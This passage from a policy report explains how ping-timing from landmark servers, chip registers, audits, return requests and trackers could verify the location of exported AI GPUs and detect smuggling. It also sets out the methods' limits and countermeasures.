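Owners can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but they can't make it arrive before a signal could have covered the distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* therefore describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence". A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one could be due to distance, network congestion or deliberate delay. A reply that takes more than 200 ms doesn't rule out any location, since nowhere on Earth is much more than 20,000 km from the landmark.

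### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a licence places a GPU in Kuala Lumpur, and an investigator wants to know whether it has gone to Shenzhen. The nearest landmark is in Singapore. These are the shortest possible round-trip times over fibre, leaving out processing time (t = 0):

| Place | Straight-line distance from Singapore | Shortest round-trip time |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | about 300 km | 3 ms |
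| Jakarta | about 900 km | 9 ms |
| Ho Chi Minh City | about 1,100 km | 11 ms |
| Hainan island, China | about 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | about 2,600 km | 26 ms |

If the GPU replies to the Singapore landmark in 10 ms, it must be within 1,000 km of Singapore. That rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, including Shenzhen, from which a reply would take at least 26 ms. The GPU could still be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. If it also replied to a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 1 ms, it would have to be within 100 km of that city.

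A 30 ms reply would raise the limit to 3,000 km, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. The delay wouldn't be evidence of smuggling, because a poor network route between Malaysia and Singapore could also explain it.

### The time spent signing

Now suppose the journey takes 10 ms as before, but the GPU needs another 20 ms to sign the reply, and nobody has measured how long signing should take. The landmark records 30 ms and has to assume that the signal could have been travelling the whole time:

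200 km/ms × 30 ms ÷ 2 = 3,000 km

The GPU hasn't moved, but the limit on its distance is now three times as large and encloses about nine times the area, so the measurement no longer rules out Shenzhen.

Laboratory tests could recover some of the lost precision. If they showed that no genuine GPU can sign in less than 15 ms, the investigator could subtract 15 ms from the total. The limit would fall to 1,500 km and exclude Shenzhen.

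Subtracting too much, however, makes the distance limit too short. Suppose the investigator subtracts 20 ms because that is the average signing time, but some GPUs can sign in 8 ms. One of these GPUs in Shenzhen could reply in 26 + 8 = 34 ms. Subtracting 20 ms would leave 14 ms, which gives a limit of 1,400 km and wrongly clears the GPU. The investigator must therefore set t to the shortest signing time anyone could achieve, including an owner who has tuned the hardware for speed.

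Another approach keeps the slow signature out of the timed part. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan that builds on the IAPS report of the same title, would have the chip first prove its identity over an encrypted connection, then answer a series of quick pings. This gives much cleaner timings, but the unsigned replies could again come from a computer far from the GPU. According to the plan, most GPUs can't run the exchange themselves, so the host's processor would do it.

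Under the plan, the processor should therefore pass on only messages the GPU has signed. But if every timed reply needs a signature, the measured time again includes the time spent signing. Chips that combine a processor and a GPU in one unit reduce the problem, because the two can't be in different cities.

### Upper limits and best estimates

The distance limit is usually much larger than the real distance. IAPS shows this with measured times between real cities and an imaginary chip. A Japanese company installs the chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka, about 400 km away. The average one-way time between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 ms:

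4.665 ms × 200 km/ms = 933 km

IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. The circle reaches North Korea, but IAPS discounts that possibility because the country has poor internet connections.

In IAPS's other scenario, the company resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 ms, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away, although Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. Tokyo is also within that limit, so the chip could be in either city. The company has therefore failed to rule out China, which IAPS considers enough reason to investigate.

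Engineers who want to estimate a chip's likely distance, rather than only its maximum distance, need to measure how long signals take in practice. Landmarks have known locations, so engineers can have them ping one another and fit a curve that converts delays into likely distances. The implementation plan suggests a curve that puts about 95% of the measured pairs within the predicted distance. With such a curve, engineers might find that a 10 ms reply in Southeast Asia nearly always comes from within 600 km, though the physical limit is 1,000 km.

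The narrower circle is more useful for finding a chip, but the chip could be outside it. About 5% of the pairs used for calibration are further apart than the curve predicts, and a smuggler might choose an unusually fast connection. It seems best to use the physical limit to clear chips and the best estimate to decide where to look for the others.

Even the physical limit depends on the choice of signal speed v. Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km/s, so a cautious verifier might allow 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. The result in the Singapore example would stay the same, since a 10 ms reply would still exclude everything beyond 1,500 km. But in the Osaka example, the limit for the honest chip in Tokyo would rise from 933 km to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. IAPS tried the stricter rule on real ping times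 and thinks it might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

### Hong Kong and Shenzhen

It is hard to tell from reply times which side of a border a chip is on, because the distances that matter are short. The centres of Hong Kong and Shenzhen, for example, are about 30 km apart. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS wouldn't need to tell the two cities apart, but they make a good test of the method.

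Suppose a landmark in central Hong Kong times a GPU in a data centre 10 km away. The shortest possible round trip is 0.1 ms, while a round trip to central Shenzhen would take at least 0.3 ms. The measurement would rule out Shenzhen only if the reply arrived in under 0.3 ms after subtracting t. That leaves less than 0.2 ms for all network equipment delays and any variation in signing time. An unexplained delay of 1 ms would add 100 km to the distance limit, more than three times the distance between the cities. The 20 ms of signing time from the Singapore example would add 2,000 km.

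At other borders, permitted and prohibited locations are a little farther apart. IAPS gives the examples of Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, about 100 km apart, and of Seoul and Qingdao in China, about 600 km apart. If the landmark is in the permitted city, moving the chip from there to the other city raises the minimum reply time by 1 ms in the first case and 6 ms in the second. The implementation plan recommends especially dense networks of landmarks around Taiwan and South Korea.

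### Placing the landmarks

*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* calculates how close a landmark must be to a chip. Its example allows a maximum reply time of 6 ms, in which a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could reach a border 900 km away and return. The paper assumes that a real network takes 0.03 ms per kilometre travelled, six times as long as a straight fibre, so an honest chip would have to be within 100 km of the landmark to reply in time. That assumption is pessimistic for well-connected cities. At the speed IAPS gives for Tokyo and Osaka, the landmark could be about 260 km from the chip.

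The best place for a landmark is close to the chips it checks. Each extra 100 km between the landmark and the border would add only 1 ms to the minimum time for a signal from the other side, but about 2.3 ms to an honest chip's reply on a route like the one between Tokyo and Osaka.

IAPS thinks a few landmarks would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because these regions are so far from the restricted countries. East Asia and parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need about one for each major city or subregion. IAPS expects several dozen could cover the world. That is far fewer than researchers use to find unknown computers on the internet, but ruling out one country is easier than locating a chip that could be anywhere.

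Landmarks inside China would give more precise results for chips there, but the Chinese authorities could tamper with the machines. An export check doesn't need these landmarks, because its main purpose is to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted country.

A landmark's connection matters as well as its location. The implementation plan gives preference to data centres with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use, because a cloud company's private network can add delays unrelated to distance. Owners also have to open their firewalls to the landmarks, since normal security settings often block pings from outside.

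### Repeated measurements and indirect routes

Congestion can delay one message by many milliseconds without delaying the next. A landmark should therefore send several pings, typically about 20, and keep the fastest reply time. If the replies took 14, 11, 10 and 37 ms, the landmark would use 10 ms, because the chip can't be further away than its quickest reply allows. Using the average, 18 ms, would only make the circle larger.

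Repeating pings doesn't help if every message takes the same long route. Internet companies choose routes to suit their contracts and capacity, so the routes are often not the shortest. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to a server in New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. It covered 11,050 km, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart.

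Some routes are much slower relative to their distance. IAPS found an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At 356 ms, the distance limit is 35,600 km, which covers every point on Earth, so such a reply to a landmark in Seoul would not narrow down the chip's location.

Honest owners may have slow connections for many other reasons, such as cable repairs. The implementation plan recommends comparing measurements over several hours or days and flagging a chip only if the odd results continue.

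**Proxies.** A proxy is a computer that relays messages for another computer, and a virtual private network (VPN) works similarly. If a GPU in Shenzhen uses a proxy in Kuala Lumpur, a message from the landmark in Singapore has to travel through Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back. The shortest possible round trip is about 28 ms, compared with 26 ms by the direct route. A proxy can hide the GPU's internet address, but it can't shorten the trip if the GPU itself must sign the reply. If the landmark accepted unsigned replies, the proxy could answer in the GPU's place in 3 ms.

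**Satellite links.** A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator, so a round trip through one takes nearly half a second. A data centre that relied on such a link would fail a timing check even if its reported location were true. Satellites in low orbits cause much less delay, and over long distances their signals could arrive sooner than signals in fibre. IAPS considers this a possible way to beat the fibre limit, but notes that it would take much more effort and that converting the signal between fibre and radio or laser adds delay.

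### How accurate timing has been in practice

Most accuracy figures come from studies that located ordinary computers on the internet. According to the implementation plan, Kohls and Diaz (2022) had an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks sampled from a network of 3,500. The plan reports similar precision in the United States, with 450 landmarks, for *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a location protocol designed to work even if some participants lie. IAPS cites a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues with a median error of less than 10 km, but only where there were plenty of well-placed landmarks. For delay-based methods in general, IAPS gives an accuracy range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km.

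The June 2026 measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* are more relevant because they used rented GPU servers. The researchers used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, to time two of the servers:

| Server | Devices used | Limit from the nearest useful device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site |

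The number of devices was almost the same, so the difference came mainly from how close the nearest one was. The fastest reply from the B200's server took 0.79 ms, which would still have been too slow to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

In an earlier test, the researchers timed messages from a rented server in Sofia to 48 fixed points around the world and got usable results from 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine distant cities, including Singapore, Mumbai and New York, but not Reykjavik, which is about 3,700 km from Sofia. The researchers had to use information about the server's network to exclude Reykjavik.

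These figures show how well the network part can work when nobody is cheating. The GPUs didn't sign the timed replies, so the times include no signing delay, and any computer at the site could have sent the replies. The researchers also measured the error against the locations that the rental companies claimed, so if a company had misreported its site by 30 km, the reported error would be wrong too.

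*The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, states that ping-based verification can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That is close to the limit in the B200 test, so it is realistic where a landmark is nearby and the processing time is well known, but regulators should not expect it everywhere. A more typical result is the country-level precision described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which improves greatly if the landmark is very close.

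### The H100 prototype

Supporters of timing checks often cite a prototype already tried on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as "rudimentary" but successful. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the prototype's landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. The general design Grunewald described to Transformer is the timed reply explained above.

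The prototype suggests that existing H100s can be used in such a check without new hardware, and that rented servers can act as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald, Transformer and CAIS Action Fund all mention H100 prototypes, but none of them reports the number of landmarks, the reply times, the error in kilometres, how long the H100 took to sign, or how much that signing time varied. The signing time and its variation would be the most useful numbers to publish, because a variation of 10 ms would matter more than almost any decision about where to put the landmarks.

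Google Cloud Run was convenient for a demonstration, but a permanent system might need to host its landmarks elsewhere. Google's private network may add the kind of delay that the implementation plan warns about, and an enforcement agency would want to know exactly which building each landmark was in.

Published information about the accuracy of Nvidia's own method is similarly vague. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the method is about as accurate as other internet-based services. Those services range from good to very poor in accuracy, so it's unclear from this comparison whether Nvidia could tell which of two neighbouring countries a chip is in.

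### GPS, address lookup and network topology

GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but AI Frontiers and Transformer both note that its signals are weak and often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Each site would need an antenna outside, and the receiver would then show the antenna's location, which might not be the chip's.

Ordinary GPS signals are also easy to fake, because they carry no signature. IAPS cites researchers who built a working spoofing device for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Europe's Galileo satellites now offer signed signals, which are much harder to fake. The implementation plan suggests these as an additional check for data centres near borders, but IAPS warns that an attacker may still be able to record a signed signal and play it back later.

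Address lookup uses a database that lists where internet addresses are supposed to be. It costs almost nothing, and the chip doesn't have to take part. But *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that VPNs and proxies easily defeat it.

Topology methods estimate a device's location from the networks around it. A mobile phone in a city can be located to within 50 to 500 metres from the transmitters it detects, but an AI chip has no antenna for this. Investigators would instead have to trace the path the chip's messages take through the internet. The chip's owner controls the start of that path and can route the messages through another country.

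Of the kinds of geolocation, only ping-based verification met CSET's four criteria, but CSET's summary doesn't give separate ratings for each method. Most of the entries below are therefore inferences from those criteria and from what IAPS reports, and the last row assumes that the chip signs the reply:

| Method | Verifiable? | Accurate? | Secure? | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Partly; the owner's equipment supplies the position | Very, if the signal reaches the antenna | No; anyone can fake ordinary signals | Yes, with an antenna |
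| Address lookup | Yes, for the connection but not the chip | Varies; often good enough to name a country | No; a VPN or proxy can hide the origin | Yes |
| Network topology | Partly; outsiders can trace some of the path | Varies with the region | No; the owner can change the path | Yes |
| Timed replies | Yes; the landmark makes the measurement | Usually to a country, away from borders | Yes, according to CSET | Yes |

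The weaker methods can still support a timing check, because a careless smuggler may fake one kind of evidence and forget the others. For example, if a chip's reply times suggest it is in Malaysia but its messages pass through Guangzhou, an investigator should find out why.

### Longer delays

An owner can lengthen a delay by holding back replies or sending them along a roundabout route. The effect depends on how the verifier uses the measurement. If the verifier uses the physical limit on signal speed to calculate the chip's maximum distance, extra delay only enlarges the circle of possible locations. The true location stays inside that circle, so the owner can hide where the chip is but can't prove a false location.

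Best estimates are more vulnerable because they treat a longer delay as evidence of greater distance. An owner can move the estimated position by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites work by Gill and colleagues (2010), who moved estimated positions by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Smaller shifts were easier to hide. An owner might therefore pass off a chip in Kaliningrad as one in Gdańsk, but would have great difficulty passing off a chip in South Africa as one in Canada.

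Some owners may have legitimate reasons to add delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a secure processor that works with the chip and can delay its replies to reveal less about the chip's location. For example, a GPU in Kuala Lumpur that could answer a request from Singapore in 5 ms might wait another 12 ms. Its maximum possible distance from Singapore would rise from 500 km to 1,700 km, which would still exclude China but conceal which country in the region the GPU was in.

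The simplest countermeasure is a maximum reply time. For a GPU registered in Kuala Lumpur, the Singapore landmark might reject any reply that took 20 ms or longer after subtracting t, since the signal could then have come from Hainan. A chip that replied too slowly would count as unconfirmed, even if its owner blamed the network. Adding delay would then be a poor way to hide a chip, but the rule would also leave some honest owners' chips unconfirmed because of bad connections.

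### Shorter delays and false landmarks

Shortening a delay is harder, but it can make a distant chip look close. Companies can lease dark fibre (unused optical cable) to avoid much of the congestion and many of the detours on the public internet. IAPS considers this a serious weakness because most of the research it reviewed assumes that nobody will do it.

Dark fibre can make best estimates of a chip's location wrong, but the physical limit on its distance still holds. Light travels no faster in a leased cable than in any other ordinary fibre, so a chip in Shenzhen would still need at least 26 ms to answer Singapore. Best estimates, however, assume the internet's usual delays. If a curve predicts that a 28 ms reply comes from within 1,700 km, a chip in Shenzhen with a nearly direct cable could wrongly appear to be outside China.

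The limit fails only if a link carries signals faster than light travels in ordinary fibre. To allow for such links, the verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum for v, but it would then clear fewer honest chips. IAPS also suggests checking the path of the messages and asking internet exchanges, where networks connect to each other, whether the traffic went that way.

A landmark that reports false times can make even the strictest distance limit wrong. If a compromised server in Singapore recorded 5 ms for a reply that took 30 ms to arrive from a chip in Shenzhen, the chip would appear to be within 500 km of the server. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km.

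Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In the B200 test, one of the 169 devices that responded recorded a time of under a millisecond, although its registered location was far away. Even light could not have covered that distance in that time, so the registered location must have been wrong. Relying on it would have ruled out the B200's true site. The researchers looked for the location that agreed with the most devices and discarded the exception.

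*BFT-PoLoc* applies the same idea to deliberate cheating. Its participants sign their measurements, and its calculations tolerate some false ones. This protects against a few bad landmarks but not against someone who controls most of the landmarks near the chip, so different companies should probably run them. The implementation plan would also require landmarks to prove that they are running the approved software.

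### Stolen keys and the need for a register

All of these calculations assume that only one chip can produce the signature. If somebody extracted the key from a GPU in Shenzhen, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could use it to sign replies in a few milliseconds, and even accurate timing would then locate that computer rather than the GPU.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes a second test of identity, so that a thief would need more than a chip's key to impersonate it. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips, which the maker would measure and record before sale. Later, a trusted server would send the GPU a new challenge, check that the answer matched the recorded fingerprint, and time the reply. Because the GPU would have to run the fingerprint test within the timed period, any variation in the test's duration would make the distance limit less precise.

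A chip register makes several of these tricks harder. If BIS knows only that a chip should be outside China, a smuggler can aim for any plausible location. But if the register lists a site in Kuala Lumpur, the replies have to fit that site on every check, at every nearby landmark, for as long as the smuggler uses the chip. IAPS thinks this would force smugglers to buy chips registered close to where they wanted to use them. Even then, they could stop the chip from replying.

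## Handling silent chips, wrong locations and follow-up inspections

When a chip stops replying, the company or agency that runs the checks sees only a gap in its records. Other alerts give an investigator more information, but any alert, including silence, can have an innocent cause.

### Four kinds of alert

| Alert | Innocent causes | Suspicious causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
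| No report | Shipping, storage, repair, a power cut or a new firewall setting | Somebody has diverted the chip or unplugged it to avoid a check | Did neighbouring chips stop at the same time? |
| Failed attestation | An expired nonce, new firmware or a fault at Nvidia's service | Altered firmware, or an old version with known flaws | Does the chip fail again with a new nonce? |
| Reply too slow for the declared site | Congestion, a cable repair or a VPN | The chip is somewhere else, and a computer at the site may be forwarding its replies | Are other chips at the site slow too? |
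| One identity at two sites | A register error, or a module that moved between two readings | Somebody has copied the chip's key, or two sites are sharing one chip | Can both sites answer at the same moment? |

Comparing a chip with its neighbours will settle many of these cases. If every GPU in a building suddenly replies 15 ms later than before, the internet provider has probably changed the route. If only the eight GPUs in one server slow down, a route change is unlikely to be the cause.

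Reply times can't reliably reveal a short move, such as one between neighbouring data centres. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Timing is more useful when one signed identity appears at two sites. Suppose the sites are in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, about 1,200 km apart, and a landmark server in each city sends a different nonce at the same moment. If both signed replies arrive within 2 ms, each signer must be within 200 km of its landmark. No single GPU could be that close to both cities, so two devices must hold the same key. If one reply takes 12 ms or more, a single GPU could be answering for both sites. When timing shows that there are two devices, the method in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* might help show which is the original. It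 recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

Sometimes the evidence directly suggests that chips are in a prohibited country. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) says that Lava, a security firm, discovered monitoring systems that anyone on the internet could read. They had Chinese internet addresses and showed data from 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Lava cautioned that a proxy or VPN could have relayed the traffic through China from elsewhere. If the exposed data included UUIDs, an investigator with a chip register could look up who had bought the GPUs.

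A chip in China may be there legally. Crawford cites a House committee's finding that, in the six months from December 2025, the Commerce Department cleared Chinese companies to buy 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. An investigator therefore has to check a chip's authorisation before calling its location wrong.

### Why silence is the hardest case

A silent chip could be anywhere. Chips can't answer a landmark server if they are in transit, in storage, under repair or on a network with no outside connection.

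The number of chips in storage can be very large. According to Crawford, Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Washington had opened a route for licensed H200 sales, but Beijing hadn't approved imports on that scale. An import policy could therefore keep hundreds of thousands of GPUs silent for months.

A smuggler doesn't need to enrol a chip, and a chip that was never enrolled won't cause an alert unless someone has it on a register and expects it to report.

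Resales make it harder to know whom to ask. The first buyer may say that it sold the chip, and so may the second. CSET therefore recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and verifying it, even if the chip changes hands several times. That entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

### One silent chip in five

Suppose a register lists 1,000,000 chips. Smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them, all of which are silent. Another 2% of the remaining 995,000 are silent for ordinary reasons:

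995,000 × 0.02 = 19,900 ordinary silent chips

5,000 + 19,900 = 24,900 silent chips in total

5,000 ÷ 24,900 ≈ 20%

About one in five silent chips is therefore diverted. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of honest owners' chips are silent. If only 0.5% were silent, about half of all silent chips would be diverted. If 10% were, fewer than one in twenty would be.

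For a fast-growing fleet, 2% may be too low. Suppose makers sell a third of the registered chips each year, and each chip spends six weeks between the factory and its first use. About 38,000 chips, or nearly 4% of the register, would then be silent at any time because they were not yet in use. The operator could avoid most of these alerts by asking each buyer for an installation date and expecting no replies before then. But a smuggler could give a late date and have until then to move the chips.

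A 20% chance of diversion justifies a polite question to the owner but not an accusation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. One silent chip would hardly meet that standard. A piece in Tech Policy Press raises the opposite concern, that law-abiding firms would waste time and money reporting false positives. This example has 19,900 of them.

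### Waiting longer and grouping chips by buyer

Waiting helps because most honest owners' chips come back. A technician repairs the server, or the building gets its power supply. Diverted chips mostly stay silent. With some plausible rates of return, the example might develop like this:

| Silent for at least | Honest owners' chips | Diverted chips | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19,900 | 5,000 | 20% |
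| 30 days | 6,000 | 5,000 | 45% |
| 90 days | 2,000 | 5,000 | 71% |

The table assumes that the smugglers diverted all 5,000 chips more than 90 days ago. A GPU diverted yesterday looks the same as one that broke yesterday, and a 90-day rule would give its new owner three months of use before anybody asked about it. The Commerce Department may have to choose a waiting period itself, because the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act doesn't define a "reasonable" time for repairs.

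Grouping chips by buyer and site works faster, because smugglers tend to divert chips in batches. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight GPUs each, those servers would hold more than 7,300 GPUs. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months.

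Suppose the 5,000 diverted chips in the example came from ten buyers, each of whom bought 1,000 chips and diverted 500. At the ordinary rate of 2%, an honest buyer of 1,000 chips would have about 20 silent ones. Each of these ten buyers would have about 510, 98% of them diverted.

Real data would be messier, because honest owners' chips also go silent in batches. Suppose 20 other buyers of the same size, all honest, each have 500 silent chips because of a network failure or an unfinished building, accounting for 10,000 of the 19,900 ordinary silent chips. The investigator now has 30 buyers to look into, ten of them smugglers. If 15 of the honest buyers reconnect their chips within 30 days, the investigator has 15 companies left to call, and two-thirds of them are smugglers. In the original list of 24,900 silent chips, only one in five had been diverted.

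A careful smuggler could buy through many front companies and divert only a few chips from each. If 1,000 companies each diverted five of their 1,000 chips, each would have about 25 silent chips instead of 20, and nobody would notice the difference. But running that many front companies takes a lot of work, and they may share an owner, reseller or delivery address. The register should therefore group buyers by who controls them, using ownership research like Kondi's work on Megaspeed.

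### Isolated data centres

Some honest owners keep their chips on isolated ("air-gapped") networks to protect sensitive data, so those chips will never answer. In the example, they would be among the 2,000 still silent after 90 days. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act gave companies the option of periodic on-site audits because of such sites, and the June text keeps that option.

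An auditor can still get a signed reply inside an isolated building. The auditor would bring a laptop with recent copies of Nvidia's reference values and revocation data, connect it to a server and send a nonce. If the auditor has confirmed that no cable or radio link leads out of the building, the signature must come from a GPU inside it, so the auditor doesn't need to time the reply.

Owners of isolated sites should declare them before the chips are exported and agree to a schedule of audits. The register could then mark those chips as expected to be silent between audits and leave them out of the daily alerts. If owners could declare a site isolated after its chips had gone silent, smugglers could use the declaration as an excuse.

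### What to do about a suspicious buyer

Avellar and Grunewald propose running continuous timing checks, adding occasional video checks, and saving site visits for high-risk exports and unexplained alerts. They disagree with CSET about some of the steps. The table lists return requests under CSET's heading "mail-in inspections", which seems to be the closest match.

| Step | What it can show | Main weakness | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's assessment |
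|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the owner | Whether the owner has a consistent explanation | The owner can lie | Not rated | Not assessed |
| Directed video walkthrough | Equipment with the right labels, apparently at the site | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium | Not secure enough |
| Return request | The owner can produce the chip within a day or two | Swapped labels, or a chip flown in from nearby | High | Not secure enough |
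| Site visit with attestation | Genuine chips were in the building that day | Labour, and access to foreign premises | High for site visits in general | Meets all four criteria |

The investigator can ask where the chip is, when it last ran and who has the paperwork. A good answer is one that someone else can confirm. For example, a repair depot can confirm that the chip is under repair if it has the chip's serial number, and a new owner can confirm a sale.

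An investigator can also learn from a refusal, as in Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after the company resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Three weeks earlier, however, Megaspeed said that it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. The two accounts may refer to different inspections.

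Huang also said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). That would be only mildly reassuring if Megaspeed had kept inspectors away from some of its equipment. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia was still investigating because of recent press reports about Megaspeed.

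A vendor that cuts off a suspicious buyer may not keep chips away from it, because the buyer may be able to get the same chips from somebody else. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In a **directed video walkthrough**, one of the site's staff carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor gives instructions. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor choose which racks to open and ask staff to hold up a code during the call, which makes it harder to substitute a recording. The camera should also sign the time and location of the video.

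Live AI-generated video is the main threat, and a convincing fake would have to respond to each instruction immediately. A simpler fraud would be to film real servers with false labels. The auditor can guard against this by having the GPUs on camera sign a fresh nonce. However, the signatures could come from GPUs elsewhere unless the auditor also times them.

Permanent cameras are an alternative for high-risk sites. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other's recording. They also suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around guarded equipment, a system borrowed from nuclear inspections, so that a cheat would have to defeat the cameras and the lasers at the same time.

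**Return requests.** BIS would pick a chip by serial number and ask the owner to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send the chip secretly from another country. Staff there would check the chip's identifiers against the register and then return the chip. BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk locations, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

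The deadline is weaker evidence when a prohibited country is nearby. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could fetch one GPU in time. Doing this repeatedly, for chips that BIS picked at random, would be expensive and might attract customs officers' attention. CSET's doubts about security are more serious. Somebody could put the requested chip's label on another GPU, so the receiving office should switch on the GPU and check its signature. That requires a compatible server and trained staff, which few embassies have.

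Return requests are particularly useful for chips in storage, which can't reply to a landmark but are easy to mail. They work less well for some newer systems, such as Nvidia's GB200, which has two GPUs and a CPU on one board, so the owner would have to send the whole board.

**Site visits.** Inspectors first ask for the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. On arrival they confirm the identities of those staff, partly because of the impersonation alleged in the Super Micro case. They then check a random sample of serial numbers, look for signs of tampering on the labels and make sure the machines work.

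Running an attestation on each sampled server lets inspectors check the chips themselves, not just their labels. The inspectors should use their own laptop and nonces, and briefly disconnect the server from outside networks so that a GPU elsewhere can't respond in its place. They also have to insist that anything that is off be switched on.

Inspectors need a larger sample to detect a smaller diversion. If a buyer has diverted 500 of its 1,000 GPUs, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. If the buyer has diverted only 50, the chance falls to about 23%, and the inspectors would need to ask for nearly 60 GPUs to raise it to 95%. They can improve their chances much more by asking first for the GPUs that have gone silent.

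A visit can expose a fraud even if the inspectors don't have a list of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a building that is obviously too small for the number of chips its owner claims to have. NVIDIA's own checks of customers' sites could also expose fraud, but a government inspector has less commercial interest in the result.

Visits to declared sites can miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early focus on particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, a perfect inspection of AI chips in Kuala Lumpur would not reveal chips in a warehouse that isn't on the inspectors' list. Investigators still need tips, customs records and financial data to find such places. In November 2026, for example, Bloomberg reported that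 two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

### Trackers in shipments

None of these steps shows where a chip goes between the factory and the data centre. Chip companies used to have employees watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That was expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard to do for millions of chips.

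In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* summarises the report. The authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation, and Reuters couldn't establish how many there were or which agencies took part. Nvidia denied involvement, saying it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products.

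Unlike a timing check, a hidden tracker works while the chips are switched off and doesn't need the buyer's cooperation. It can also show the chips' route, which may lead investigators to a warehouse or freight company they didn't know about.

But a tracker in the packaging stays behind when somebody repacks the servers, as the logistics firm allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Its battery will eventually run out, and a smuggler who expects trackers can search for them. The authorities also need either a warrant or the company's consent to use one, according to Reason. Trackers therefore suit shipments that investigators already suspect. For other shipments, a deadline for the first signed reply after delivery may be the best available check. A buyer who missed the deadline could have the chips in a warehouse or could have sent them abroad, and a return request would help distinguish the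 two.

### Lawful location, restricted user

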